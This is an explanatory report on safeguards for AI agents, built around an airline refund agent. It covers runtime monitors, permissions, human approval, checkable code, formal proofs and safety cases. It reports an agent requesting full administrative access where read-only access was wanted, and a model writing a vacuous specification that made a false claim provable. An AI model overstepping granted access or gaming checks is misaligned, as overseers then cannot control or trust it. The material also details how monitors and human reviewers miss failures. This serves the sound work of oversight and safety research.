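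Suppose the stove is on and the agent is out of the kitchen. At each step it has a 60% chance of going back, a 30% chance of staying away a little longer, and a 10% chance of passing the time limit. The chance that it passes the limit before it goes back is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.6) ≈ 14%

If going back ends the danger, the probability of staying safe is about 86%. A monitor with a 90% threshold would step in at this point, while one with an 80% threshold would wait.

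Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tried two ways of stepping in, using GPT-4o mini in a simulated household and a threshold of 90%:

| Response to a predicted danger | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Add a warning to the prompt | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Halt the agent | 2.60% | 10.42% |

Halting prevented nearly all the unsafe behaviour but also most of the useful work. The warning kept most of the usefulness, but it can't guarantee safe behaviour because it works only if the model acts on it.

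False alarms are the main difficulty. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also tested the monitor on Apollo, a driving system that does not use a language model. With the threshold at 30%, the monitor raised no false alarms on safe drives and warned before every violation, but in three of the seven scenarios the warning came less than a second ahead. At 50%, the false-alarm rate was 75%. At 70%, the monitor gave its longest warning, almost 39 seconds, but its alarms were useless because it also raised them on every safe drive.

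The probabilities are rough because thirty runs per scenario are too few for the error bounds that the researchers discuss. Those bounds would require at least 185 runs for the driving models and 530 for the household ones. The estimates will also be wrong if the chosen facts leave out something important, such as how full the pot is.

A monitor that learns from examples can miss whatever its examples leave out. Huang trained one on the benchmark's scores, and it caught 161 of the 231 failures but none of the 30 forbidden restorations. When he trained it on those restorations instead, it caught 22 of them, but 42 of its 64 alarms were for runs that had not broken the rule.

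False alarms become a bigger problem when the failure is rare. Suppose a monitor at the refund desk catches 90% of severe failures and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other runs. With 50 severe failures per million requests, it would catch 45 and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so a clerk reviewing the alarms would find a severe failure in only about one of every 223.

### Permissions, delays and staged release

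Gates and monitors have to distinguish good calls from bad ones. Narrow permissions avoid this problem by making the agent unable to do certain kinds of damage. If the refund tool accepts only a booking number and always refunds the card used to buy the ticket, no message can make the agent send the money to a stranger's card.

Narrow permissions take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a *sandbox*, an isolated environment for the agent's tools, as safe but laborious because someone has to configure each new capability. Users are tempted to grant too much instead. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written standing permissions for commands. Many of these permissions allowed any Python program to run, which is almost the same as allowing everything.

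Agents can also request more access than a task requires. When an Anthropic employee wanted read-only access to billing data, Claude chose a role with full administrative control over the account. An automated check detected the mismatch and blocked the request. The check would not have been needed if the agent's own account had been unable to grant such a role.

Anthropic's scale for rating harm by agents depends largely on whether anyone can reverse the harm. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. An airline can lower the scores of some of its agent's actions by holding each refund for a day before the bank sends it, marking bookings as deleted without erasing them, and keeping backups that the agent's login cannot access.

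*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) warns that as agents become more independent, people may regain control only after the important actions have happened. A built-in delay gives people some time to intervene, but only if someone notices the mistake before the delay ends. A slightly excessive refund will probably go unnoticed during a one-day delay, and restoring a backup cannot recall an email that contained a passenger's home address.

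Releasing a change in stages limits the number of people it can harm. Anthropic first used its automated check internally, then made it the default for individual and team plans in August 2026, while leaving it optional for large companies. An airline could give a new version of its agent 5% of requests, or about 950 a week. A fault that affects one request in a hundred would reach about ten passengers in the first week instead of 190. But if severe failures occur 50 times per million requests, the first would take about 21 weeks on average to appear in the trial.

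### How well people catch rare errors

Organisations often ask a person to approve actions that no written rule can judge. Anthropic tested how well this works by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a programming study. Partway through each session, the researchers changed the text of one approval request to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests.

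Anthropic's automated check, which uses a model to classify each command, blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. The automated check is not a gate in the strict sense because it cannot guarantee that a dangerous command will be blocked.

Anthropic had an interest in this result, since it was about to make the automated check the default. The testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake could not damage anything of their own. Evidence from real sessions also favors the automated check but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own settings, so those who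 approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of individual requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. They may read plans more carefully because plans come up less often and describe the whole approach. They may also reject many plans as a matter of taste, so the rejection rate does not show that they would notice a dangerous one.

Rarity itself makes people more likely to miss things. Psychologists have studied this *low-prevalence effect* mostly with visual searches, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people missed about 10% of common targets but 30% to 40% or more of rare ones. When targets were rare, people could still tell them from other objects about as well, but needed more evidence to report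 one. Earlier studies found much the same pattern in radiologists and airport screeners as in novices.

A clerk who approves refunds reads text instead of searching images, so the size of the effect may differ. But severe failures in the refund example, at one request in 20,000, are much rarer than the targets in these experiments. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a luggage experiment in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

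People also check a machine's output less carefully when it has usually been right. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced.

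Reviewers who check an agent's work often check the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a programming agent whose code was sometimes wrong but still passed the basic tests. The participants found and corrected 28 of 71 such defects. They rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they missed.

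Almost all of them had done some extra checking. In one task, the code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In 23 of the 71 cases, participants did only general checks, such as asking the agent to look over its own code. In five others, they produced a result that exposed the defect but did not recognise what it meant.

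People who found a defect had spent 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed one. Experienced programmers did better than beginners, but frequent users of agents did no better than occasional ones. The study probably overestimates how well people do in practice, because a third of the tasks contained a hidden defect and participants saw their results halfway through, after which their success rate rose from 28% to 51%.

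A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Just six people had a correct task in between, so this is weak evidence about how quickly attention fades.

A clearer display of the agent's steps may not solve the problem either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) first watched people use a web-browsing agent. When the task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error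 they were more confident that the agent was right. Each study had only twelve participants, so a modest gain in accuracy could have gone undetected.

### Keeping reviewers alert

Many obvious remedies for the low-prevalence effect have failed. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of an image they have not looked at. Studies disagree about whether having two people do the same search helps. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) suggests that a second person may add little because reviewers who see the same low rate of errors both become less likely to report one, and tend to miss the same cases.

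Mixing in known targets works better. Becker and colleagues had people search 250 displays for a letter T among shapes like the letter L. A tenth of the displays contained a T. When the researchers added 50 displays that all contained a T, and pointed it out after each answer, people found more of the Ts in the original displays. Airports similarly project images of weapons into the X-rays of passengers' bags.

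An airline could put invented bad refunds into its clerks' approval queue and cancel any that the clerks approve. This would also let the airline measure how many errors the clerks catch, which it can't learn from real errors because some go unnoticed. But in a further experiment by Becker and colleagues, adding targets mainly helped people find targets that resembled the added ones. Invented refunds for the wrong amount might therefore do little to help clerks notice a refund to the wrong person. According to its title, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* also found that added test cases did no better than having two people read each image.

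### What approval costs

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that nobody can start a long task and leave it running if the agent asks for approval before every command. Each approval may be quick. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) reports that people took about 14 and 24 seconds on average to step in and help an agent that uses websites. They also had to keep watching the agent to know when to step in, which was a larger burden.

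Checking only at the end can also waste time, because an early mistake may spoil all later steps. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, wrote a program that chooses when to ask for confirmation by comparing the time a check takes with the time lost if an error is found late. In an experiment with 48 people, using these checks during the task took 13.54% less time in total than checking once at the end. The checks saved the most time when the error came early and added a little when it came late. In a smaller, earlier study, one participant preferred doing the job themselves to checking every step.

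*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch serious errors by reviewing outputs alone, so they have to supervise the agent while it works. For refunds, the best time to check is just before the payment, when the error is visible and no money has been lost.

The amount of review also depends on how well the deployment picks out its doubtful cases. *READY or Not* (2026) measures how much human review an agent needs to reach a given reliability. According to Wang, Wen and colleagues, it found two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points, but to reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. An airline that compared only their accuracy would have missed a large difference in staff costs.

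Suppose clerks approve all one million of the airline's refund decisions, spending thirty seconds on each. This takes about 8,300 hours a year, or $250,000 at $30 an hour. The agent's 50 severe failures cost $1 million. If the clerks catch no larger a share of these failures than Anthropic's testers did, they save at most $136,000, which is much less than their time costs.

The airline could instead have clerks approve only refunds above $1,000. If these are 2% of requests and include all the severe failures, having a clerk spend three minutes on each would cost $30,000 a year. At the same 13.6% success rate, the reviews would save more than they cost. The clerks would probably do better than that, because they would have more time for each decision and one in 400 of the refunds they review would be a severe error, instead of one in 20,000. The other 98% of passengers would not have to wait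 for a clerk.

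## Having the model write a program that can be checked

Gates, monitors and clerks check an agent's decisions while it handles real requests. An airline can instead have a language model write the refund program. People and tools check that program before passengers use it, and no model helps decide live cases.

### Writing the refund program

The airline gives the model its refund policy and a description of the booking database. The model might write this function:

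```
def decide(reason, booking, now):
    if hours_between(booking.made_at, now) <= 24: return "refund"
    if booking.cancelled_by_airline:              return "refund"
    if booking.cabin == "business":               return "refund"
    if reason in booking.insured_reasons:         return "refund"
    return "refuse"
```

A reviewer can match each line of the function to a condition in the policy. The result depends on four yes-or-no questions, which have 16 combinations of answers, and the function should refuse in exactly one of them. Sixteen tests cover every combination, and a few more check times on either side of the 24-hour limit.

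The model may write different code if asked twice, but only the version that passed the checks serves passengers. A vendor's update to the model can't change that version, and the reviewer reads any later edit before it goes live.

Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Compiled AI*, tested this approach with Claude Opus 4.5. The model writes functions of 20 to 50 lines, and software inserts them into templates that people have already tested. Each program then goes through four checks:

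1. Scanning tools look for security flaws.
2. Other tools check the grammar of the code and the types of data it uses.
3. The program runs on sample inputs in an isolated environment.
4. Software compares its output with known right answers.

If a program fails a check, the model receives the error and tries again. On 400 tasks that involved turning a written request into a function call, 384 programs passed. The other 16 ran without error but produced wrong values, so only the fourth check caught them. An airline with no known answers to compare against would have put those 16 programs into use.

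Trooskens and colleagues report that the programs that passed were 100% reliable. This is weak evidence of how they would handle new requests, because a program that answers a request correctly once will do so every time someone repeats it. The reduction in token use is clearer. Writing a program took 9,600 tokens, while having the model handle a request directly took 552, so the program used fewer tokens in total from the 18th request onwards.

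### A model for reading, code for deciding

The function needs a reason for each request, which passengers can pick from a menu. If they write letters, the airline can use a mixed design, in which a model turns the letter into fields and code does the rest. The passenger with the thirty-hour-old ticket and the mother in hospital would get her answer like this:

1. The model reads her letter and fills in the booking number, the passengers who want a refund, and one reason from a fixed list.
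2. Code rejects the form if a field is empty or the reason is not on the list.
3. Code fetches the booking and checks that it belongs to the customer who is logged in.
4. The function above runs. None of the four conditions holds, so it returns a refusal.

The model has no refund tool, and the booking time comes from the database, so a passenger can't change the result by writing a moving letter or giving a false date. If the model misreads the passenger's reason, that can affect the decision only for insured passengers. If 10% of requests come from insured passengers and the model misreads the reason in 1% of letters, about one request in 1,000 could get the wrong decision.

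The severe failure from the earlier refund example can still happen. If one pupil drops out of a school trip and the model lists all forty passengers, the code will refund every ticket that qualifies. The airline could add a rule that sends any request for more than five tickets to a clerk.

Trooskens and colleagues also tested a mixed design on 5,680 invoices with varied layouts and poor scans. They compared it with hand-written text patterns and with a model that handled the whole invoice:

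| Approach | Key fields right | Line items right |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns only | 20.3% | 59.7% |
| Model handles the whole invoice | 80.0% | 74.5% |
| Program calls the model to read fields | 80.0% | 80.4% |

The mixed design read the key fields no more accurately than the model alone. It can limit the consequences of a reading error, but a fifth of the key fields were still wrong. Newer models would probably do better.

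For some tasks, a model has to read very little. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes Baya, a system that generates a program for each task on a website. In 616 of 627 executions, no text from the website reached a model while the program ran. In the other 11, a model read some of that text but could only return a value, because the program had already fixed the possible operations. Instructions hidden in a web page therefore could not redirect the program the way they might redirect an agent. A refund desk that accepts letters would need the model much more often.

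### Proofs that cover every input

Larger programs have too many combinations of conditions to test, but a mathematical proof can cover them all. A *proof assistant* such as Rocq is software that checks every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. Kleppmann argues in *Prediction* (2025) that language models are well suited to writing such proofs, because the proof assistant rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

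Proving software correct used to take a huge amount of work. The seL4 *kernel*, the core of an operating system, has about 8,700 lines of code. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) presented proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with the company Theorem on the project. The researchers took 239 tests from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that finds crashes by feeding software huge numbers of generated inputs. They turned these tests into mathematical statements about compiled programs, the machine instructions that a chip runs. Claude wrote the proofs and Rocq checked them.

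EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes one proof that covers every input under 64 MB, more inputs than any amount of testing could. The proof shows that the program exits normally on each of them, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

The work took a few weeks and produced the 180 million lines of proof reported in Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the earlier tests had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

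Comparing a few weeks with 20 person-years exaggerates the progress, because the proofs establish different things. The seL4 proof shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires, whereas the OSS-Fuzz proofs rule out only certain kinds of failure. Each OSS-Fuzz proof also covers only the parts of a library that one test program uses. The programs run a single thread on a RISC-V chip with a fixed amount of memory. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes Anthropic's caveat that most people run these libraries on other chips and link them differently. Leip's team has proved a property of a program for the common x86 chips, but that proof assumes one specific processor and no outside interference.

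Ruling out crashes would not help the refund desk much. If the model had written "48" instead of "24", the function would run without crashing but pay the wrong people. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such errors logic bugs and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

To rule them out, the airline would have to prove a property of the refund rule itself. category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a similar proof for a payment network, showing that every transaction the network accepts can pay its fee, even though some accounts may dip into their reserves. The proof covered a mathematical description of the system and took four person-weeks in July 2025, when agents were much less help with such work.

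### Whether a validated agent still needs its model

Benthall and Clark (2025), in *Validity Is What You Need*, argue that an organisation able to validate an agent thoroughly may no longer need a large language model at the agent's core. They say general benchmarks are not enough, because a model's training data does not include the organisation's private circumstances, the vendor may change the model, and the people responsible need evidence about their own use of it. The organisation therefore has to state its goals precisely and turn them into tests and guardrails. By then it knows the task well enough to build the system from simpler parts, such as rules engines or small specialised models. Some of its validation tools could produce the answers themselves.

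For example, a check that catches every wrong application of the airline's 24-hour rule has to work out the right answer for each booking. The airline can then use that check instead of the model to make the decision.

The argument is weaker when people can recognise a right answer but can't write a rule for finding it. Clerks can mark whether a model chose the right reason for each of 3,000 letters, but their marks don't give the airline a program that can read new letters. The invoice test had right answers to compare with, yet text patterns found only a fifth of the key fields. Someone could surely write better patterns, and Benthall and Clark would also accept a small language model for this step. The airline could train one on the marked letters and run it on its own machines, where a vendor couldn't change it without notice. However, the airline could still only estimate the learned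 model's errors from samples.

Part of their case is also out of date, because it rests on the weak reasoning of models from 2025 and earlier. The argument about validation doesn't depend on that part.

### Rules that nobody can write down

Clerks who waive the deadline for family emergencies may consider how ill the relative is, how soon the flight leaves and whether the story makes sense. The airline could instead write the rule "waive the deadline if a parent is in hospital" and treat every passenger with a parent in hospital the same way. But it would then refuse a passenger whose grandmother is in hospital, even if that grandmother raised her.

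One way to find unwritten rules is to extract them from past cases. *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) turns agents' run records into mostly fixed workflows. Its workflow for requesting money through a payment app needed 11 calls at run time, compared with 34 in the records. The workflow passed 15 of 21 tests on held-out cases. It failed when a case needed a branch that had never appeared in the records, and it escalated those cases instead of acting. The software would not build a workflow for a second task because the records did not establish how to carry out an irreversible step.

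Two tasks are very little evidence, but both responses would be sensible at a refund desk. Past waivers cover only emergencies that have already happened, so code built from them should pass any unfamiliar emergency to a clerk.

An organisation can also move work into code gradually. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026) describes a production system that starts with agents and turns the tasks they have repeatedly done well into fixed workflows. Some of these workflows still call a model to interpret or classify text, and others run without one. The airline could begin with an agent for all refunds, move the standard cases into code, and keep the agent or a clerk for the waivers.

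### Mistakes in the specification

A proof shows only that a program has the stated property. If the airline proves only that every refund meets at least one of the four conditions, the program could still refuse every request. The airline must also prove that every request meeting a condition gets a refund.

Models make subtler mistakes of this kind when they write specifications. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a model that had to formalise a wrong step in a calculation, which claimed that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The model declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. In logic, anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. Tolmach and Klaus also cite a study in which 89.5% of an agent's formal statements passed the software's checks but only 60.5% were faithful to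 the original. They work for a company that sells verification, but readers can check the arithmetic in their example themselves.

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, recommends naming the properties someone has proved instead of calling a program "verified". He adds that correctness is harder to define for software closer to its users. A proof about a program also doesn't cover whatever the program runs on. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes a file-compression program that ten agents wrote and proved correct. Testing revealed a memory error in the software that ran it.

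Tests therefore remain useful after a proof. In the project with Theorem, Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the programming language Python and proved that it matched a formal description of the language. OpenNET reports that the researchers then compared it with the real Python on more than 1.7 million random programs. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, leaving roughly 850 differences, all known edge cases. The airline could run its new program on last year's requests and have clerks examine every case where its decision differs from the original. This would probably reveal the unwritten waivers for family emergencies.

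### Reviewing code that nobody wrote

People who did not write a program may not understand it well enough to find its mistakes. Gavran (2026) writes in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* that coding agents "leave a hole in our understanding of the programs they write". In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people supervising a coding agent missed most of the hidden defects.

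The programs in *Compiled AI* were also more complex than human code. Their average *cyclomatic complexity*, the number of independent paths through a piece of code, was 23.8, compared with 8.

Trooskens and colleagues print an example program with an apparent mismatch that a reviewer would have to notice. The program decides whether an insurer will pay for a GLP-1 drug, a treatment for diabetes and obesity. A model reads the patient's notes, and code approves the drug for anyone with type 2 diabetes, or with a body mass index (BMI) of at least 30 if an earlier treatment has failed. The specification requires a check that the BMI is between 10 and 100, but the printed program instead checks a blood-sugar value that plays no part in the decision. A reviewer would have to ask whether the BMI check is in the code that reads the notes, which the example leaves out.

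Theorem's *lf-lean* proposes to save reviewers' time by having people define once how to generate specifications for a whole class of tasks, and having machines check each result. The company used this method to translate programs from one proof language to another, where each translation can be checked against the original. An airline could do the same when rewriting its old refund program, but not when starting from a policy document, because it would have no original program to check against.

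A mistake that gets past review can do harm on the scale of Robodebt, because the program will apply it to everyone. But the airline can spend days reviewing a function that will decide a million requests a year, while a clerk approving those requests one by one has only seconds for each.

### Misread letters

Checks on the form of a field cannot catch a wrong value that is plausible. If the model wrongly records that a patient has diabetes, the GLP-1 program will approve the drug, and its records will show that it applied the rule correctly. Trooskens and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and recommend monitoring the extracted values while the system is in use, though they did not study how those values change over time.

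To confirm that severe misreadings are rare, the airline needs as many test letters as it would need test runs for an agent. It has to repeat the test when it changes the reading model, but not when it edits the refund rule.

The airline can catch some errors by showing passengers the fields before the code runs. A teacher who asked for one refund will probably notice if the form lists forty. A passenger who would gain from an error may not report it, so the airline still needs the rule that sends large requests to a clerk.

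## Safety cases and standards: combining the evidence

Suppose an airline has put a gate in front of its refund tool, run its agent on 200,000 test requests and asked clerks to check a sample of refunds every week. It still has to decide whether this is enough to let the agent handle refunds. It can set out its reasoning in a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Nuclear and aerospace engineers have written safety cases for decades.

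Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, build safety cases from three elements. A *claim* is a true-or-false statement, such as "the agent cannot look up passengers' addresses". *Evidence* is something a reader can check, such as a test report or the list of the agent's tools. An *argument* is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. People often leave out the argument, as in "The agent passed 500 tests, so it is safe", which gives no reason why 500 tests are enough to show what will happen to a million passengers.

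Arguments usually rest on *assumptions*, which are statements accepted without proof. A careful safety case also lists *counter-arguments*, which are specific reasons a claim might be false. For example, the airline may have taken all its test messages from its web form, while real passengers also forward old emails. The airline can then test the agent on emails too, or limit the claim to requests from the web form.

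### A small case for the refund desk

The main claim is that fewer than 15 in every million refund requests lead to a severe failure, the break-even rate from the earlier example. To keep the case short, we assume that only three kinds of severe failure are possible: a large refund that the rules forbid, the disclosure of a passenger's address, and a large refund that the rules allow but nobody requested, such as refunding forty school trip tickets when only one pupil has dropped out.

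| Claim | Evidence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| The desk pays no refund that the written rules forbid | Reviewers read the gate's code, tested all 16 combinations of conditions and checked every route to a payment | The booking records are correct |
| The agent discloses no addresses | None of its tools returns an address | Nobody adds a tool that does |
| Fewer than 15 requests per million lead to a large refund that nobody requested | The agent made no such refund in 200,000 test runs | The test requests resemble real ones, and the judge recognises such refunds |
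| These results still hold in daily use | The airline pins the model version, repeats the tests after each change and has clerks check 500 requests a week | The vendor announces every change that affects the agent |

The argument is that the gate and the narrow permissions rule out forbidden refunds and disclosed addresses, so the whole allowance of 15 per million can go to unrequested refunds. By the rule of three, 200,000 runs without an unrequested refund are just enough to show with 95% confidence that the rate of such refunds is below that limit.

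The weakest part of the safety case is the judge that decided whether each test run contained a severe failure. Checking every run record by hand would take too long, so the judge is probably a language model. If it misses half of all unrequested refunds, the bound doubles to 30 per million and the main claim no longer follows. The weekly sample would be slow to reveal the problem, because at 30 severe failures per million, clerks who check 500 requests a week would find one about every 67 weeks.

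The airline can test the judge by hiding 100 invented failures among the run records. If the judge finds them all, its miss rate for failures of that kind is probably below 3%. The airline could also make the desk depend less on the judge by applying the $1,000 cap on payments. The cap would raise the break-even rate enough that the agent would stay below it even if the judge missed half the failures.

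The list of severe failures is another weak point, because no test can show that it is complete. For example, the table does not cover the possibility that the agent could cancel a booking a passenger wanted to keep and leave her stranded abroad.

### Guarantees, test scores and bounds

The gate gives an exact guarantee for the rules it enforces, as long as its assumptions hold. A benchmark score of 500 out of 500 describes only those 500 tasks and the runs that produced it. A statistical bound applies to future requests only if the test requests resemble them, and even then it has up to a 5% chance of being wrong.

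These results also call for different responses to an incident. If one forbidden refund gets past the gate, the guarantee is false and the airline has to find the flaw. A single unrequested refund is only weak evidence against the bound, because the desk handles about 83,000 requests a month, and at a rate of exactly 15 severe failures per million, about 71% of months would contain at least one. Four or more in one month would be much stronger evidence, since that would happen in only about 4% of months at that rate.

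A safety case can go wrong by treating met criteria as proof of safety. Lee and colleagues illustrate deductive reasoning with a document-evaluation system that has four layers of protection. The system meets the criteria for each layer, including a success rate above 95% on fairness and robustness tests, so they conclude that it is "acceptable and safe". Strictly, this shows only that the system met its criteria. At the refund desk, a 5% failure rate would mean 50,000 failures per million requests.

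Confidence also falls as a case relies on more bounds. If two bounds each have 95% confidence, the guaranteed confidence that both are right is only 90%. With ten, it is 50%. To keep 95% confidence overall with two bounds, the airline needs 97.5% for each, which takes about 23% more clean runs per bound.

### Checks that fail together

Suppose two automated reviewers examine every refund the agent proposes, and each misses 10% of the bad ones. If their misses are independent, 1% of bad refunds get past both. If both reviewers use the same model and miss the same refunds, 10% get through. An airline that does not know how much their misses overlap can claim only that the two reviewers together miss no more than 10%.

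Anthropic's approval experiment shows that even a person and a model can miss the same dangerous commands. The company's automated check let through about 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The human testers refused 13.6% of all the commands, so if their misses had been independent of the automated check's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116. They caught six, probably because some of the commands that got past the check also looked harmless to the testers.

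A similar problem arises when the same language model judges both the test runs and the live refunds. If it never detects refunds sent to the wrong passenger, the airline will have 200,000 clean tests followed by a year of clean monitoring. The monitoring adds no evidence about that error, even though it appears to confirm the tests.

Tests can also share wrong *labels*, the answers that testers count as correct. In Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a submission to a US government standards centre, Rabanser, Kapoor and three colleagues warn that wrong labels and ambiguous tasks distort measurements of reliability, especially calibration. At the refund desk, one employee might write both the gate and the test labels. If she misreads the insurance rule, the gate will pass every test and still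 refuse passengers who are owed a refund.

The airline can reduce this overlap by having different people write the gate and the answer key, and by having clerks check part of what the model judges. But they would all still be reading the same policy, so an ambiguous sentence in it could mislead them all.

### Templates for AI safety cases

Lee and colleagues published their templates in January 2026, after reviewing 112 studies on safety cases and structured safety arguments. They found three common gaps. Many cases claimed that a system was no worse than an existing one without establishing how safe that one was. Many did not state how independent, recent or repeatable their evidence was. At most a tenth of the studies linked their claims to monitoring of the system in use.

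They propose four patterns for problems that recur with AI systems:

| Problem | Pattern | Possible use at the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Some dangers appear only in testing | Limit the claim to stated conditions, then explain, fix and retest each failure | The agent confuses old and new requests in pasted emails |
| No agreed right answers exist | Show that the system is no worse than an accepted alternative | Clerks disagree about which family emergencies deserve a waiver |
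| The system keeps changing | Compare each version with the last and watch live indicators | The vendor retires the model |
| Several limits apply at once | State in advance how to combine them and which takes priority | Fewer wrong payments mean more wrong refusals |

Using the patterns means stating things that are easy to leave vague, but two of the patterns need care. "No worse than the existing system" is a low standard if the existing system is bad. A benefits agency could have met it by replacing Robodebt with a system that did slightly less harm. For a changed system, the template requires evidence of "no statistically significant degradation", but when failures are rare, a small test will nearly always find none. A 500-task comparison would almost certainly miss an update that raised the rate of severe failures from 5 to 50 per million. The airline therefore needs an upper bound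 on the new version's failure rate as well as a comparison with the old one.

Lee and colleagues tried the pattern for when right answers are missing on a government pilot for scoring *tenders*, companies' bids for public contracts. Two people normally score each bid, but GPT-4o replaced one of them, working from the bid and the scoring rules. On 200 synthetic cases, the two human reviewers were inconsistent with each other 3.0% of the time, compared with 2.8% for the person and the model. Both figures were below the 5% limit, and they concluded that the government could safely adopt the system.

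That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. The test measured agreement, not correctness, so a model that shared the human reviewer's bias toward well-written bids would have scored well. The difference of 0.2 percentage points is less than half a case out of 200. If each case counted as either consistent or inconsistent, 2.8% would be five or six cases, and the 95% upper bound on the true rate would be slightly above the 5% limit. Lee and colleagues used a different method, based on resampling the data, and report with 95% confidence that the rate was below the limit. The safety case also contains no evidence about rare, serious errors, such as awarding a contract to a company that should have been disqualified.

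### Three layers of probabilistic guarantees

A position paper from May 2026 proposes a way to calculate how safe an agent is from separate guarantees about its parts. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that no single check can ensure an agent's safety, because the necessary facts become available at different times. Their example is a robot that a caregiver sends to three rooms in a care home to check on the residents and bring them water:

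1. The *user layer* checks the plan before the robot looks at its surroundings. It rejects a route through a bathroom with the cameras on.
2. The *operational layer* checks whether conditions are ones in which the robot may work. It blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and sets a speed limit in a dim corridor.
3. The *functional layer* controls the robot's movements. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor, and limits the force of its arm.

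Each layer has a *contract*, which is a guarantee that a stated property holds with some probability if a stated assumption is true. One layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption. At a refund desk, the layers might check that the proposed refund matches the passenger's request, that the booking record allows it, and that nobody has already paid it.

Bensalem and colleagues use illustrative success rates of 95%, 90% and 92%. If no two layers ever fail on the same run, their failure rates add up to 5% + 10% + 8% = 23%, so all three succeed in at least 77% of runs. This minimum holds whether or not the failures are independent. An exact calculation is possible if engineers know how well each layer works on runs that have passed the earlier ones:

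P(safe) = P(user) × P(operational | user) × P(functional | user and operational)

With illustrative values of 95%, 94% and 96%, the result is 85.7%.

Another formula in the paper makes a system look safer than it is. The formula adds the probability that each pair of layers fails together to the 77% minimum, and the paper presents the total as a better minimum. The total is actually a maximum, because a run in which all three layers fail contains three such pairs, so the formula adds back too much. If all three layers failed on the same tenth of runs and never otherwise, the formula would give 100%, although only 90% of runs would be safe. In the paper's example, it gives 83.0%, while the exact figure from the same failure rates is 82.6%.

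The paper also points out that assuming independence is pessimistic when layers share a model, which is correct if all the layers must succeed. If three layers each succeed on 90% of runs, assuming independence gives an overall success rate of 72.9%, but the actual rate is 90% if they always fail on the same runs. For checks that back each other up, assuming independence is optimistic, as with the two automated reviewers at the refund desk.

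Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet reliably estimate the probabilities in their formulas for language-model agents. Each step of a run depends on the steps before it, so standard formulas for independent samples do not apply. The uncertainty grows with every layer, and a shared model can make several layers fail together. When the model changes, engineers must re-estimate all the probabilities. Until researchers solve these problems, the formulas are, in the paper's words, "a principled certification target rather than deployable certificates".

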